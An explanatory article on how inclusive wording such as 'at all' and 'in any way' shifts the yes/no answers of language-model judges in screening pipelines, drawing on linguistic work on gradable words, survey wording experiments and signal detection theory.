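# How inclusive wording such as "at all" and "in any way" biases yes/no screening by language models

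## How language models screen text, and where the wording enters

A screening pipeline asks a language model the same yes/no question about every item in a collection and acts on the answers. The items can be research abstracts, forum posts, web pages or the outputs of another model. Software puts each item and the question into a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. The model answers yes or no, and the software keeps the items that got a yes, counts them, or passes them to a second stage, often review by a person.

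An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores text, including the output of other models. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. It separates evaluators, which assess another system's output, from annotators, which label text for later analysis or training. Both can work through yes/no questions, so the wording of the question matters for both.

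People build such pipelines when there is more text than anyone can read. Medical researchers use them to select studies for evidence reviews, and online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. AI developers use them to filter training documents for new models, and safety researchers use them to label what a model said or did in a test. Their main attraction is speed. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) ran models over 119,695 abstracts, the search results behind 23 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They put the maximum for a person using screening software at about two abstracts a minute. At that rate, one person would need roughly a thousand hours to screen them all.

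### The same question in three wordings

Suppose a headphone maker wants to find the criticism in its customers' messages. Its staff could put any of these questions to a model:

- Does this message criticise the product?
- Does this message criticise the product at all?
- Does this message criticise the product in any way?

One customer writes that the headphones sound great and fit perfectly, though the cable could be a little longer. This criticism is so small that a reader could fairly answer no to the plain question. A no is hard to defend when the question includes "at all" or "in any way", because these phrases make the slightest degree, amount or respect enough for a yes. Phrases that do this, including "any", are inclusive wording. A question's threshold is the least degree of a property that counts as a yes. The headphone message is a borderline item because it has the property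 only slightly, or only in a minor respect. An angry complaint should get a yes under all three wordings and pure praise should get a no, so the meaning of inclusive wording should mostly affect answers about borderline items.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from the social sciences that separates the concept a researcher has defined, the indicator that scores the cases, and the resulting scores. In a screening pipeline, the indicator is the judge, including its prompt. Adding "at all" to the prompt therefore changes the indicator but not the definition in the project plan, so the scores may no longer measure what the plan describes.

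Prompts used in practice do contain such phrases. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for conference papers in which people had evaluated long machine-written texts. They prompted three models to answer yes "if any form of human rating, annotation, or qualitative evaluation is present".

Other prompts narrow what counts as a yes. *Lie to Me* (2026) studied whether models admit what influenced them. A model received a multiple-choice question with a hint and changed its answer to match. Three LLM judges then read the model's written reasoning and decided whether it showed that the hint had influenced the answer, "not just that the hint was mentioned". If the researchers had asked whether the reasoning referred to the hint in any way, a bare mention would have been enough for a yes.

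### Checking the answers

To find out whether a judge is right, researchers compare its answers with reference labels, which are usually made by trained people and are taken as correct for the intended definition. Say the headphone maker has 1,000 messages with reference labels, and 100 of them are true positives, meaning they should get a yes under its definition. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on its reference label and the judge's answer.

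| | Reference label yes | Reference label no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model answers yes** | 90 (correct yes) | 45 (false positive) | 135 |
| **Model answers no** | 10 (false negative, a miss) | 855 (correct no) | 865 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | true share of positives in the collection | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
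| Positive rate | share of all items that the model labels yes, rightly or wrongly | 135 / 1,000 = 13.5% |
| Recall | share of true positives that the model labels yes | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of true negatives that the model labels yes | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | share of items labelled yes that are true positives | 90 / 135 = 67% |

Medical papers call recall "sensitivity", and one minus the false positive rate "specificity". Without reference labels, only the positive rate can be calculated out of the five. In the example, that rate overstates the amount of criticism by a third, even though the judge missed ten critical messages.

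Precision depends on the collection as well as on the judge. Sanghera and colleagues tested their prompts on 800 abstracts, about a third of them eligible for the reviews, and the best precision was 0.927. In the full set, about one abstract in 440 was eligible. The model and prompt combinations they carried forward to the full set still had recall between 0.756 and 1.000, but their precision was between 0.004 and 0.096. When nearly every abstract is ineligible, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false positives than true positives.

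Mei and colleagues used three models to screen 8,408 papers, then checked some of the results by hand. The pipeline kept a paper if at least two models answered yes to both of two questions, one on long-form generation and one on human evaluation. That left 1,891 papers. People read 356 of these and confirmed that 284 met both criteria, a precision of 80%. The researchers also read 50 papers that had passed the long-form question but not the one on human evaluation, and found three that should have been kept.

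They report this as a false negative rate of about 6%, but 3 in 50 is the share of rejections that were mistakes. A false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the judge missed, so its denominator also includes the positives the judge accepted. Scaling both checks up to the full counts gives roughly 1,500 positives kept and 100 lost, or recall of about 94%, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on three misses. The two rates happen to agree in this collection, but they can differ widely where positives are rare.

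The phrase "any form of" could have caused some of the 72 false positives. The instructions for the human readers excluded papers in which people only supplied data for a benchmark (a standard test for models). The models' prompt had no such exclusion, so the models could accept a paper with some human annotation that the human readers would reject. But Mei and colleagues did not run a plain version of the question for comparison. No one appears to have published an experiment that adds only "at all" or "in any way" to a model's screening question and measures the change, so the effect of these phrases in pipelines must mostly be inferred from related manipulations.

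Reference labels also have weaknesses. Three researchers who screened the same 800 abstracts for Sanghera and colleagues found only 72% to 78% of the studies that the Cochrane reviews had included. Only around half of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read closely reported the guidelines that the human evaluators had followed. Without the guidelines, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluators applied a strict test or a generous one, and a model judge with an inclusive prompt may disagree with them only because it answered a different question.

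### Why the wording can escape notice

Somebody writes the prompt once, often early in a project, and the software applies it to every item. If a phrase such as "at all" shifts the answers, it shifts them in the same direction across the whole collection, so no odd result stands out and prompts a second look. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) observe in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that researchers typically choose a judge's prompt by intuition.

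Readers of the finished work may never see that prompt. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, examined 286 papers from three leading software-engineering conferences. About 70% gave the exact wording of their prompts. Only 44% compared different versions and reported how each performed, and 23% named prompting as a threat to the validity of their results. Most of these papers use models for software tasks rather than screening, so the shares in screening work may differ. Even when researchers publish the wording, it can be in a separate document from the results. Sanghera and colleagues tested prompts with five grades of bias towards inclusion, from "none" to "extreme", and put the text of all five in a supplement.

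How readily a pipeline includes papers also depends on the model and on how the models' answers are combined. Korn and colleagues used models to find their own papers, with a strict instruction to exclude anything that did not "clearly meet all criteria". With this prompt, GPT-4.1 mini had recall of 95% and precision of 69%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had recall of 78% and precision of 87%. The researchers then kept every paper that at least one of three models marked for inclusion. This made the pipeline lenient despite the strict prompt, with recall of 98% and precision of 68%.

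Two prompts can also produce similar accuracy but different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models judge whether 600 answers to exam questions were correct, using prompts at three levels of detail. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt, but false positives made up 81.3% of the judges' errors under the shortest prompt and 52.4% under the longest. The longest prompt added rules and worked examples, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a single phrase, and most of the reference labels came from the judges' own majority votes. It is still good evidence that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in the kind of errors models make.

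Comparison with human labels would catch much of this, provided that studies report the two kinds of error separately, but most studies that use an LLM judge don't explicitly make the comparison. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 papers on language generation from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 679 used an LLM judge, 433 used both a judge and human evaluation, and 254 explicitly compared the two. Those 254 are 37.4% of the papers that used a judge and 7.6% of all the papers. In 2025 alone, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, which is about a third of those that used one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this paper when they write that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies with an LLM judge explicitly validate it against people, but that figure is a share of all the papers, most of which had no judge to validate.

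The count of 254 came from a screening pipeline. A model read the 433 papers and was told to answer yes "only if" the paper made an explicit comparison. It agreed with human readers on 88.9% of a sample of 90.

Elsewhere in the same study, the strictness of the instructions varied between questions. The prompt for the final check said "only if" for two of the four main questions, whether a paper dealt with language generation (precision 0.78) and whether it used an LLM judge (0.84). It said "any automatic metrics" for the third (0.72) and used neither phrase for the fourth, on human evaluation (0.75). Yang and colleagues found that most of the errors on the last two questions came from papers that the human readers did not count as language generation, and such errors would have occurred with or without "any".

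The same caution applies to any pipeline whose positive rate moves after someone adds "at all" to the question, because at least three different effects could be at work:

- The phrase lowers the threshold in the question's meaning, so that borderline items now properly count as a yes.
- The model has a habit of giving one answer word, yes or no, whatever the question says, and the new sentence strengthens or weakens it.
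- The model's answers are unstable under rewording in general, and a change that kept the meaning would have moved them about as much.

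## What "at all" and "in any way" do to the meaning of a question

Adding "at all" to a question can produce more yes answers just by changing what the question means. Suppose an item has a property to degree m, where zero means it lacks the property entirely. A question with wording w sets a threshold t(w), and the correct answer is yes when m exceeds t(w). "At all" lowers t towards zero. The customer's mild remark about the headphone cable might have an m of 0.1. If the plain question has a threshold of 0.3, the correct answer is no, but if adding "at all" lowers the threshold to zero, the correct answer becomes yes. For a message of pure praise, with an m of zero, the correct answer is still no.

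These numbers are invented, and nobody can determine t from a sentence. But the threshold account is close to how linguists treat gradable words, which describe properties that come in degrees. *Old BERT, New Tricks* (Bylinina, Tikhonov and Garmash, 2021) points out that "tall" is gradable but "prime" isn't, since it is odd to say that 7 is more prime than 3. The paper also notes that a modifier such as "somewhat" or "extremely" changes the degree that makes a statement true, and that the answer to "Is the pizza good?" depends on how good the pizza is. In a question, "at all" plausibly lowers the degree needed for a "yes", as "somewhat" does, but by more.

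### Where the plain threshold sits

How far "at all" can lower a threshold depends on where the threshold was before, which for many words depends on context. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, give the example of NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission but expensive next to other things called Pathfinder, such as compasses and mountain bikes. Whether "the mission was expensive" is true therefore depends on what the mission is being compared with. A model that has to decide whether a message is harsh or a document is long also needs a comparison, and often has only the prompt to infer it from.

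Other adjectives have a minimum standard, so they apply to anything with more than a zero degree of the property. Kennedy and McNally's examples include "awake", "visible", "open" and "bent". They point out that it sounds contradictory to say that your hands are not wet but there is some water on them, or that a door isn't open but is ajar. By contrast, "Sam is not tall, but his height is normal for his age" is fine, because "tall" requires more than some height. Adjectives such as "full" and "straight" have a maximum standard, so a partially full glass is not full.

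Strictly speaking, then, "at all" should add nothing to a question about whether a logo is visible. Verbs such as "mention" and "contain" seem to work the same way, since a document that mentions pesticides once does mention them. "At all" can change the meaning more with "criticise" or "about", because readers normally expect a fair amount of criticism or discussion before saying yes. This is an inference from the adjectives, but it suggests that adding "at all" could have a large effect on one screening prompt and almost none on another.

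Ordinary speech is looser than these definitions. Kennedy and McNally observe that people say "I'm not awake yet" when they are awake, and call a theatre empty when a few people have turned up. They consider the explanation that such statements are false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. "At all" rules out such approximations, so it could change some answers even with a minimum-standard word, for instance when a logo is so faint that most people would call it invisible.

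Words like "tall" and "long" raise a different problem. Every document has some length, so if "Is this document long at all?" had a threshold of zero, the answer would always be yes. Kennedy and McNally argue that the scales for such adjectives have no lowest point, which is why "completely short" sounds wrong. Readers have to pick a low threshold that the question doesn't state, and two careful readers, or two models, could pick different ones.

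### "Any" and "in any way"

"Any" affects which things count, as well as how much of them is enough. Nirit Kadmon and Fred Landman proposed in 1993 that it widens the domain, the set of things a phrase covers in its context. Van Rooy's *Negative Polarity Items in Questions* (2003) illustrates this with their example, "Does Sue have any potatoes?" In contexts where "potatoes" would normally mean potatoes for cooking, "any" extends the question to other kinds.

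A wider question can be correctly answered yes in more cases. If Sue has cooking potatoes, she has potatoes of some kind, so a correct yes to the narrow question is also a correct yes to the wide one. The same holds for a lower threshold, since an m above 0.3 is also above zero. Widening the meaning can therefore turn a correct no into a correct yes, but never the reverse. If a judge switches from yes to no when someone adds "any" or "at all", something other than the wider meaning must be responsible.

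Linguists disagree about how much "any" widens the range of things a phrase covers. Manfred Krifka objected that "any" can appear where there is nothing to widen it to, as in "This sequence doesn't contain any prime numbers". According to van Rooy, Krifka thought that "any" reduces tolerance for exceptions only when the speaker stresses it. Arregui (2014), in *Examining domain widening and NPI any*, argues that in negative sentences, ordinary phrases without "any" can also strongly resist limits from context. If the same is true of questions, "Does this paper report a human evaluation?" may already be nearly as broad as "Does this paper report any human evaluation?" A lone "any" is therefore probably the mildest inclusive wording, though a broad noun can strengthen it, as in "any form of".

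"In any way" widens the set of respects in which an item can have the property. Kennedy and McNally make the related point that one adjective can fit several dimensions, with context settling which one matters. For example, a much admired statesman may have many admirers or admirers of long standing, while a much despised neighbour may have only one enemy, but a passionate one. "In any way" removes the need to choose a dimension, so the answer is yes if the item's degree of the property exceeds the threshold in at least one respect.

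Each additional way a document could relate to the topic raises the chance of a yes. For example, if an irrelevant document has a 2% chance of a slight link to the topic in each of ten independent respects, it has an 18% chance of at least one link.

### Three documents and three questions

Suppose a pipeline has to find documents about pesticide regulation, and the collection includes these three:

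- a regulator's report on which sprays farmers may use
- a forty-page history of a farm, with one paragraph on how the family coped when the government banned its usual spray
- a fruit salad recipe that says to wash the fruit

| | Is this document about pesticide regulation? | ...about pesticide regulation at all? | ...about pesticide regulation in any way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator's report** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
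| **Farm history** | No, on an ordinary reading | Yes | Yes |
| **Recipe** | No | No | Arguable |

The farm history is a borderline item whose m is small but above zero, so it gets a yes once the threshold is low enough. The recipe has no words about regulation, so lowering the threshold can't include it, but counting a different kind of connection can. People wash fruit partly to remove pesticide residues, and regulators set limits on those residues. The reader has to decide whether this chain of associations counts as a "way" of being about pesticide regulation. "At all" can lower the threshold only to zero, but "in any way" has no natural limit, because with enough steps almost any document connects to almost any topic.

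A model that answers yes to the "at all" question about the farm history is correct. But if the pipeline's owner wanted documents mainly about regulation, the reference label is no, and the model's answer counts as a false positive. For a historian who wanted every trace of the subject, the same answer would be a true positive, and the plain question would miss the document. Both errors come from a mismatch between the question and the intended definition.

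Items are at risk of misclassification if their m lies between the threshold in the question and the threshold in the definition. They become false positives when the question is too loose and misses when it is too strict. A more capable model would make these errors more consistently, because it would follow the wording more faithfully.

### When the wording hints at a no

Inclusive wording could also lead to fewer yeses. "Any" and "at all" are negative polarity items, which sound natural in negative sentences and questions but odd in plain positive statements. English speakers say "Mary didn't buy any books" but not "Mary bought any books." Van Rooy credits Ann Borkin with observing in 1971 that such words suit questions whose asker expects a no. "Some" sounds natural in positive statements, and a clinic experiment has compared "something" with "anything" in doctors' questions to patients.

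The hint is strongest with idioms for a tiny amount. "Did John lift a finger to help Mary?" sounds like an accusation. Van Rooy argues that the asker treats the question as settled for every amount of help except the tiniest. The settled answer for those larger amounts can't be yes, because anyone who gave a lot of help also gave a little, and there would be nothing left to ask. So the asker must believe that John gave no substantial help. A yes is still possible, but it would concede so little help that it would have the same practical effect as a no. Van Rooy gives the same analysis of "Does Sue have ANY potatoes?" when the speaker stresses "any".

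Unstressed "any" and "ever" are much milder. "Have you ever been to China?" is an ordinary request for information. According to Krifka, the asker thinks no is the more likely answer and uses the broader wording to make the two answers closer to equally likely. This makes the question more informative. In a card game, for example, asking whether a card is the seven of diamonds will almost certainly get a no, which tells you very little, so it is usually better to ask whether the card is a diamond.

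Van Rooy measures the difference with entropy, the average amount of information in the answers. For a yes/no question with probability p of a yes, it is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With a deck of 52 cards, this gives about 0.14 bits for the seven of diamonds and 0.81 bits for any diamond. On this view, someone who uses "any" expected a no to the narrower question, but the word also makes a yes to the question they actually asked more likely.

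Egg makes a stronger claim in *Meaning and Use of Rhetorical Questions*, that a yes/no question containing a polarity item presupposes that the answer to the same question without that item is already no. Van Rooy thinks this kind of analysis is too strong for unstressed "any", because the asker usually hasn't ruled out a yes. Screening gives another reason for doubt, because a pipeline asks the same question about angry complaints and pure praise. "Does this message criticise the product at all?" can't sensibly presuppose a no to the plain question every time. But a model that processes one message at a time may have no information that the wording was fixed in advance, and could treat "at all" as a comment on that message.

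"At all" doesn't fit neatly into either group. It refers to the bottom of a scale, as "lift a finger" does, yet a doctor can ask "Does it hurt at all?" without sarcasm. In speech, stress helps listeners tell a neutral question from a sceptical one. Written prompts usually lack that cue. Putting the phrase in capitals can add stress, but it could make the question sound more sceptical as well as more inclusive.

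Language models learn which words go with negation. Bylinina and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to compare 10,000 pairs of positive and negative sentences. "Slightly" was more probable in the positive sentence in 99% of pairs, and "particularly" in only 10%. A model could therefore also learn the hint in "at all", though these figures don't show that the hint would change a yes/no answer.

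The looser meaning of "at all" and its hint that the expected answer is no can partly cancel. If "at all" lowers the threshold in the question's meaning by 0.3, but the hint raises the judge's bar for saying yes by 0.1, the net effect is a threshold 0.2 lower. If the hint raised the bar by 0.4 instead, the judge would say yes less often than under the plain question, even though the new question is looser. Grammar gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so the net effect has to be measured by testing both wordings on the same items.

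## What inclusive wording does in surveys of people

Statisticians and medical researchers have compared people's answers to looser and stricter versions of a question. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding "at all" or "in any way", but they give a sense of how many borderline cases a lower threshold can bring in and how strongly a hint in the wording can push answers the other way.

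### "Any work at all"

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Until 1994, its interviewers first asked what each person was doing "most of last week", such as working, keeping house or going to school. If the answer was something other than working, they asked, "Did you do any work at all last week", and added "not counting work around the house". The "at all" suited the official definition, under which a single hour of paid work makes someone employed.

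But the question didn't define work. *The Role of Respondent Comprehension and Interviewer Knowledge in CPS Labor Force Classification* (Campanelli, Rothgeb and Martin, 2005; first issued in 1989) describes how researchers tested people's understanding with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people. In 1988, 38% of respondents counted volunteering as work, although the survey doesn't. Between 36% and 50% left out each of three activities that the survey does count, including painting a friend's house for two hours for $20.

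The researchers also gave the vignettes to 1,479 of the survey's interviewers, and nearly all of them knew that volunteering doesn't count. An interviewer could therefore correct a respondent who mentioned volunteering, but had no way to correct one who never mentioned a paid odd job. A screening pipeline has the same problem if people review only the items the model marked yes, because reviewers can remove false positives but can't find false negatives.

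Martin and Polivka (1995), in *Diagnostics for Redesigning Survey Questionnaires*, report the results of a 1991 telephone test in which the government randomly assigned households to the old questionnaire or a new one. The new question was "Last week, did you do ANY work for pay?", with "or profit" added if the household had a business. It dropped "at all" but kept "any", now in capitals. The new questionnaire also dropped the opening question and the phrase about housework, and added separate questions about family businesses.

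After their last interview, one household in ten judged seven vignettes. Depending on which version a household had received, interviewers asked whether it would report the person in each vignette as "working last week, not counting work around the house" or as "working for pay last week".

| Activity in the vignette | Official answer | Yes, old version | Yes, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tended bar for pay one night | Work | 78% | 85% |
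| Painted a friend's house for two hours for $20 | Work | 61% | 71% |
| Showed houses on commission but signed no contracts | Work | 89% | 61% |
| Did 20 hours of unpaid accounting for her husband's business | Work | 46% | 29% |
| Prepared a room at home for an antique shop | Work | 47% | 42% |
| Looked after his grandson for two days | Not work | 13% | 2% |
| Volunteered at a hospital for 20 hours | Not work | 36% | 4% |

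On average, people said yes to 53% of the vignettes after the old version and 42% after the new one. But the share of correct answers hardly changed, at 67% and 69%, because the new version replaced some errors with others. With the new version, almost nobody counted volunteering, but many more people left out the estate agent who hadn't yet earned a commission. Their explanations suggest that this happened because the new version made them think more about pay. When asked about the painter, 65% of people given the new version mentioned that he was paid, compared with 47% of those given the old one.

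A shift in a single threshold can't explain these results, since two activities got more yeses and five got fewer. Martin and Polivka's statistical models also fitted the data without assuming that the new wording had made people stricter in general. The wording changed how people judged particular activities. Opposite shifts like these may not show up in the overall positive rate.

Although this comparison was randomised, it is weak evidence about the effect of "at all", because the new version differed in several other ways and "for pay" probably caused most of the change in answers. The results do suggest that "at all" did not always lead people to count small jobs. After hearing the old question, 39% of respondents still wouldn't report the painter as working, although the vignette question didn't repeat the phrase.

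### From imaginary workers to real ones

The large difference in the vignettes almost disappeared when people reported their own households' work. The old version counted 57.7% of people as working and the new one 58.2%, with roughly 16,000 people in each group. The researchers had chosen borderline cases for the vignettes, whereas most real people had clearly worked or clearly hadn't. The new questions about family businesses may also have picked up work that the narrower wording would have missed.

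Where casual jobs are common, the version without "at all" did find more of the small jobs that the phrase seems designed to catch. Among people aged 16 to 19, the share reported as working rose from 40.8% to 45.5%. One member of each household usually answered for everyone, and earlier research had found that older respondents had a stricter idea of work. A parent might not have thought of a teenager's lawn-mowing as work until the question mentioned pay. The share of workers who reported fewer than 20 hours also rose, from 8.8% to 10.0%.

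The evidence from the full redesign is weaker. From July 1992 to December 1993, the government tested the final version of the new questionnaire in a parallel survey of about 12,000 households a month, while the main survey continued with the old one. The parallel survey's unemployment rate was about half a percentage point higher. Its employed share of the population was 0.7 points higher for women and 0.6 points lower for men.

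These two groups of households came from separate samples, and their surveys differed in much more than the work question. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb list other changes in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, including exact dates for "last week", new questions about layoffs, and laptops in place of paper forms. They explain that the effects of wording can't be fully separated from those of the computers.

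*The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) describes a later check that also cast doubt on the first estimates. In January 1994 the two surveys swapped questionnaires. If the new questionnaire had raised measured unemployment, the parallel survey, now using the old questionnaire, should have had the lower rate, but its rate stayed higher. Something else about the parallel survey, perhaps its sample or the supervision of its interviewers, must have contributed to the gap. The gap in women's employment did reverse, which fits a real effect of the new method, but the first estimate of that effect's size could still have been wrong. Simply comparing employment figures before and after 1994 would be even less informative about "at all", because the economy was also changing.

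### How much difficulty counts as a disability

Disability surveys show more clearly what a lower threshold does. For years, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US telephone survey, asked whether people were "limited in any way in any activities" because of physical, mental or emotional problems. Taken literally, the question covers even a slight limitation in a single hobby. In 2011 the US health department recommended that its surveys use six questions about specific difficulties, such as hearing or walking. A change in measured disability after such a switch couldn't be attributed to dropping "in any way", because the switch would also replace one general question with six specific ones.

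A randomised test from 2022 avoids the problem of changes over time. The US Census Bureau divided a sample of 120,000 addresses evenly into three groups (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023, *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*). One group got the six existing yes/no questions. Another got seven questions, mostly from the Washington Group, a body of statisticians that the United Nations set up to make disability figures comparable between countries.

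The Washington Group's questions, such as "Do you have difficulty walking or climbing steps?", have four possible answers: no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and "cannot do at all". The Washington Group's *WG Country Disability Report United States* (2025) counts people as disabled if they answer "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" to at least one question. Steinweg and colleagues also tried a lower cut-off that included "some difficulty".

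| Type of difficulty | Existing yes/no question | New question, at least "a lot" | New question, at least "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any type** | 13.9% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Seeing | 2.6% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Hearing | 4.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Walking or climbing steps | 7.4% | 4.3% | 16.0% |
| Remembering or concentrating | 5.2% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| Self-care | 2.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Living independently | 5.9% | 3.4% | 9.6% |

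The last two columns use the same answers from the same people, so the wording can't explain the difference between them. Lowering the cut-off almost quadrupled the overall disability rate. The rate for seeing rose nearly tenfold, because many people have slight trouble with their eyesight and few have a lot of trouble. The rate for living independently rose less than threefold. The effect of lowering the cut-off depends heavily on how many borderline cases there are.

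Comparing the existing questions with the new ones is harder to interpret, even though the groups were random. For example, several of the existing questions asked about "serious difficulty", a phrase the designers chose to narrow what counted as a yes. The question about walking comes closest to testing the word "serious", since the new version otherwise changed only "stairs" to "steps" and the possible answers. On the yes/no version, 7.4% of people were counted as having difficulty, which is between the 4.3% and 16.0% from the new version's two cut-offs.

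The existing self-care question asked whether the person had "difficulty dressing or bathing", without the word "serious", and the answer was yes for 2.5% of people. On the new question, 5.7% had at least some difficulty. This suggests that many people with slight difficulty answer no to a plain question, and that "any difficulty at all" might lead some of them to say yes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the new question covered self-care more broadly, with washing and dressing as examples.

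The lower cut-off may also make answers less stable. When the Census Bureau interviewed households again by telephone, at the higher cut-off the new questions generally produced fewer changes in disability status than the existing ones, but at the lower cut-off they produced more. This is partly because very few people count as disabled at the higher cut-off, so fewer yeses can turn into noes. A more complex measure of consistency gave mixed results.

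The 31.7% figure is misleading only if someone reports it as the share of people with disabilities under the stricter definition. The US National Center for Health Statistics also uses the lower cut-off, but to count people with "functional limitations".

### "Anything else" and "something else"

In a clinic experiment, a question with "any" got far fewer yeses than one with "some". Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, studied 224 patients of 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. The patients were visiting about an acute condition and had listed their concerns in a survey beforehand.

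Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to one of two questions, to ask once a patient had explained the main problem:

- Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?
- Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?

Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 53% said yes when the doctor's question used "anything" and 90% said yes when it used "something", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce...*, a summary from the US agency that funded the study. Since they had all listed more than one concern, many of the patients who said no probably still had one to raise.

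The researchers also counted unmet concerns, which patients had listed but the visit didn't address. Asking with "something" eliminated 78% of them compared with the usual visits. Asking with "anything" made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.122), but a study of this size doesn't rule out an effect. Doctors rarely asked about further concerns in the usual visits, so the 78% reflects the benefit of asking as well as the choice of word.

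The gap between 53% and 90% is the more direct comparison of the two words, but we can't tell from it whether "any" discouraged people from saying yes or "some" encouraged them. A neutral third question, such as "Do you want to address other concerns today?", would have helped separate these two effects.

A later British study, whose researchers included Heritage, didn't find the same advantage. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues randomly assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "ANY other concerns" or "SOME other concerns", or to consult as usual. The choice of word didn't seem to affect how many concerns the 321 recruited patients discussed.

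However, there was little room for improvement, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to discuss. In recordings of visits without either question, about half of patients raised further issues unprompted. The study also included patients who had booked well in advance, measured the number of concerns discussed rather than the share of yeses, and was too small to detect a modest difference. "Are there some other concerns" is also a less natural question than "Is there something else", which could have weakened the effect. The British result is a reason not to expect a gap of 37 points elsewhere, though it doesn't overturn the American one.

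### Why the results point in different directions

The disability figures rose because the analysts changed what counted as a yes. People had already answered, so no hint in the wording could have affected the comparison between the two cut-offs. In the employment test, the new wording also changed which activities people counted. "Any" appeared in both versions, so any expectation it conveys was probably similar in both, although the capitals could have made a difference.

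In the clinic, the two questions had practically the same threshold, since one more concern was enough to make yes the correct answer to either. Heritage argues that "any" suggests that the expected answer is no. If "any" also widened the range of concerns that counted, that effect must have been weaker than the suggestion of a no.

A patient with a minor second complaint may act on such a hint to avoid taking up the doctor's time, and can easily save the complaint for another day. A respondent reporting last week's work has less reason to care which answer the interviewer expects, and the patient's reasons don't apply to a model labelling a document. Still, these surveys don't show whether the hint or the lower threshold would have the larger effect in a screening question with "at all".

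### When the slightest instance should count

Inclusive wording is the right choice when the researcher wants to count every instance. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which covers US high-school students, has asked whether they have ever tried cigarette smoking, "even one or two puffs". A student who once took two puffs may not think of that as smoking, and could reasonably answer no to a vaguer question. A study of how young people start smoking would then miss that student, whereas a study of regular smokers needs a separate question about how often students smoke.

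The phrase about puffs also names the smallest amount that counts, which "at all" doesn't do. Martin and Polivka describe a similar question about work. At the end of the 1991 test, interviewers explained that they were also interested in people who worked only a few hours a week. They then asked about someone the household had reported as not working: "did (NAME) do any work at all even for as little as one hour?"

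In the group with the old questionnaire, this turned up real work for 2.9% of the people it covered, even though the earlier question had already included "any work at all". The new questionnaire had missed slightly fewer workers (2.3%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the newly reported work was casual, such as babysitting and mowing lawns. Naming one hour as the minimum may have helped people remember these jobs or realise that they counted, but the explanation beforehand or simply asking again could have had the same effect. The study had no comparison group to separate these possibilities.

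A small percentage of the people classed as non-workers can still equal a large share of the workers in some groups. Martin and Polivka estimated that the old questionnaire had missed 3.8% of workers aged 16 to 19 and 11.9% of those aged 65 and over, but less than 1% of those in the middle age groups.

The follow-up question also produced false positives. Interviewers asked everyone who said yes what kind of work it was and whether it was paid. Of the 96 yeses, 20 were not work under the official definition, so the question's precision was 79%. The phrase "as little as one hour" specified how much work was enough, but people still had to decide for themselves what counted as work.

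## Whether models lower their threshold when the wording does

If adding "at all" to a screening question raises the positive rate, the judge may have become better at finding the property, or it may be accepting weaker evidence for a yes. The positive rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, but signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, can if there are reference labels.

### Willingness and ability

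The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence for a yes. True positives give more evidence on average than true negatives, but the two groups overlap. The judge says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off. Two formulas describe its behaviour:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is recall, F is the false positive rate, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

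Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. When it is zero, the judge can't tell positives from negatives. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means the judge leans towards yes, and a positive c towards no.

The judge in the headphone example had recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The corresponding values of z are 1.28 and −1.64, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. If "at all" lowered the cut-off by half a standard deviation and changed nothing else, both values of z would rise by 0.5. Their difference, d′, would stay the same, while c would fall by 0.5. If the judge instead became better at sorting, d′ would rise and c would stay the same.

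| | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain question** | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| **Lower cut-off** | 96% | 13% | 2.93 | −0.32 |
| **Better discrimination** | 94% | 3% | 3.50 | 0.18 |

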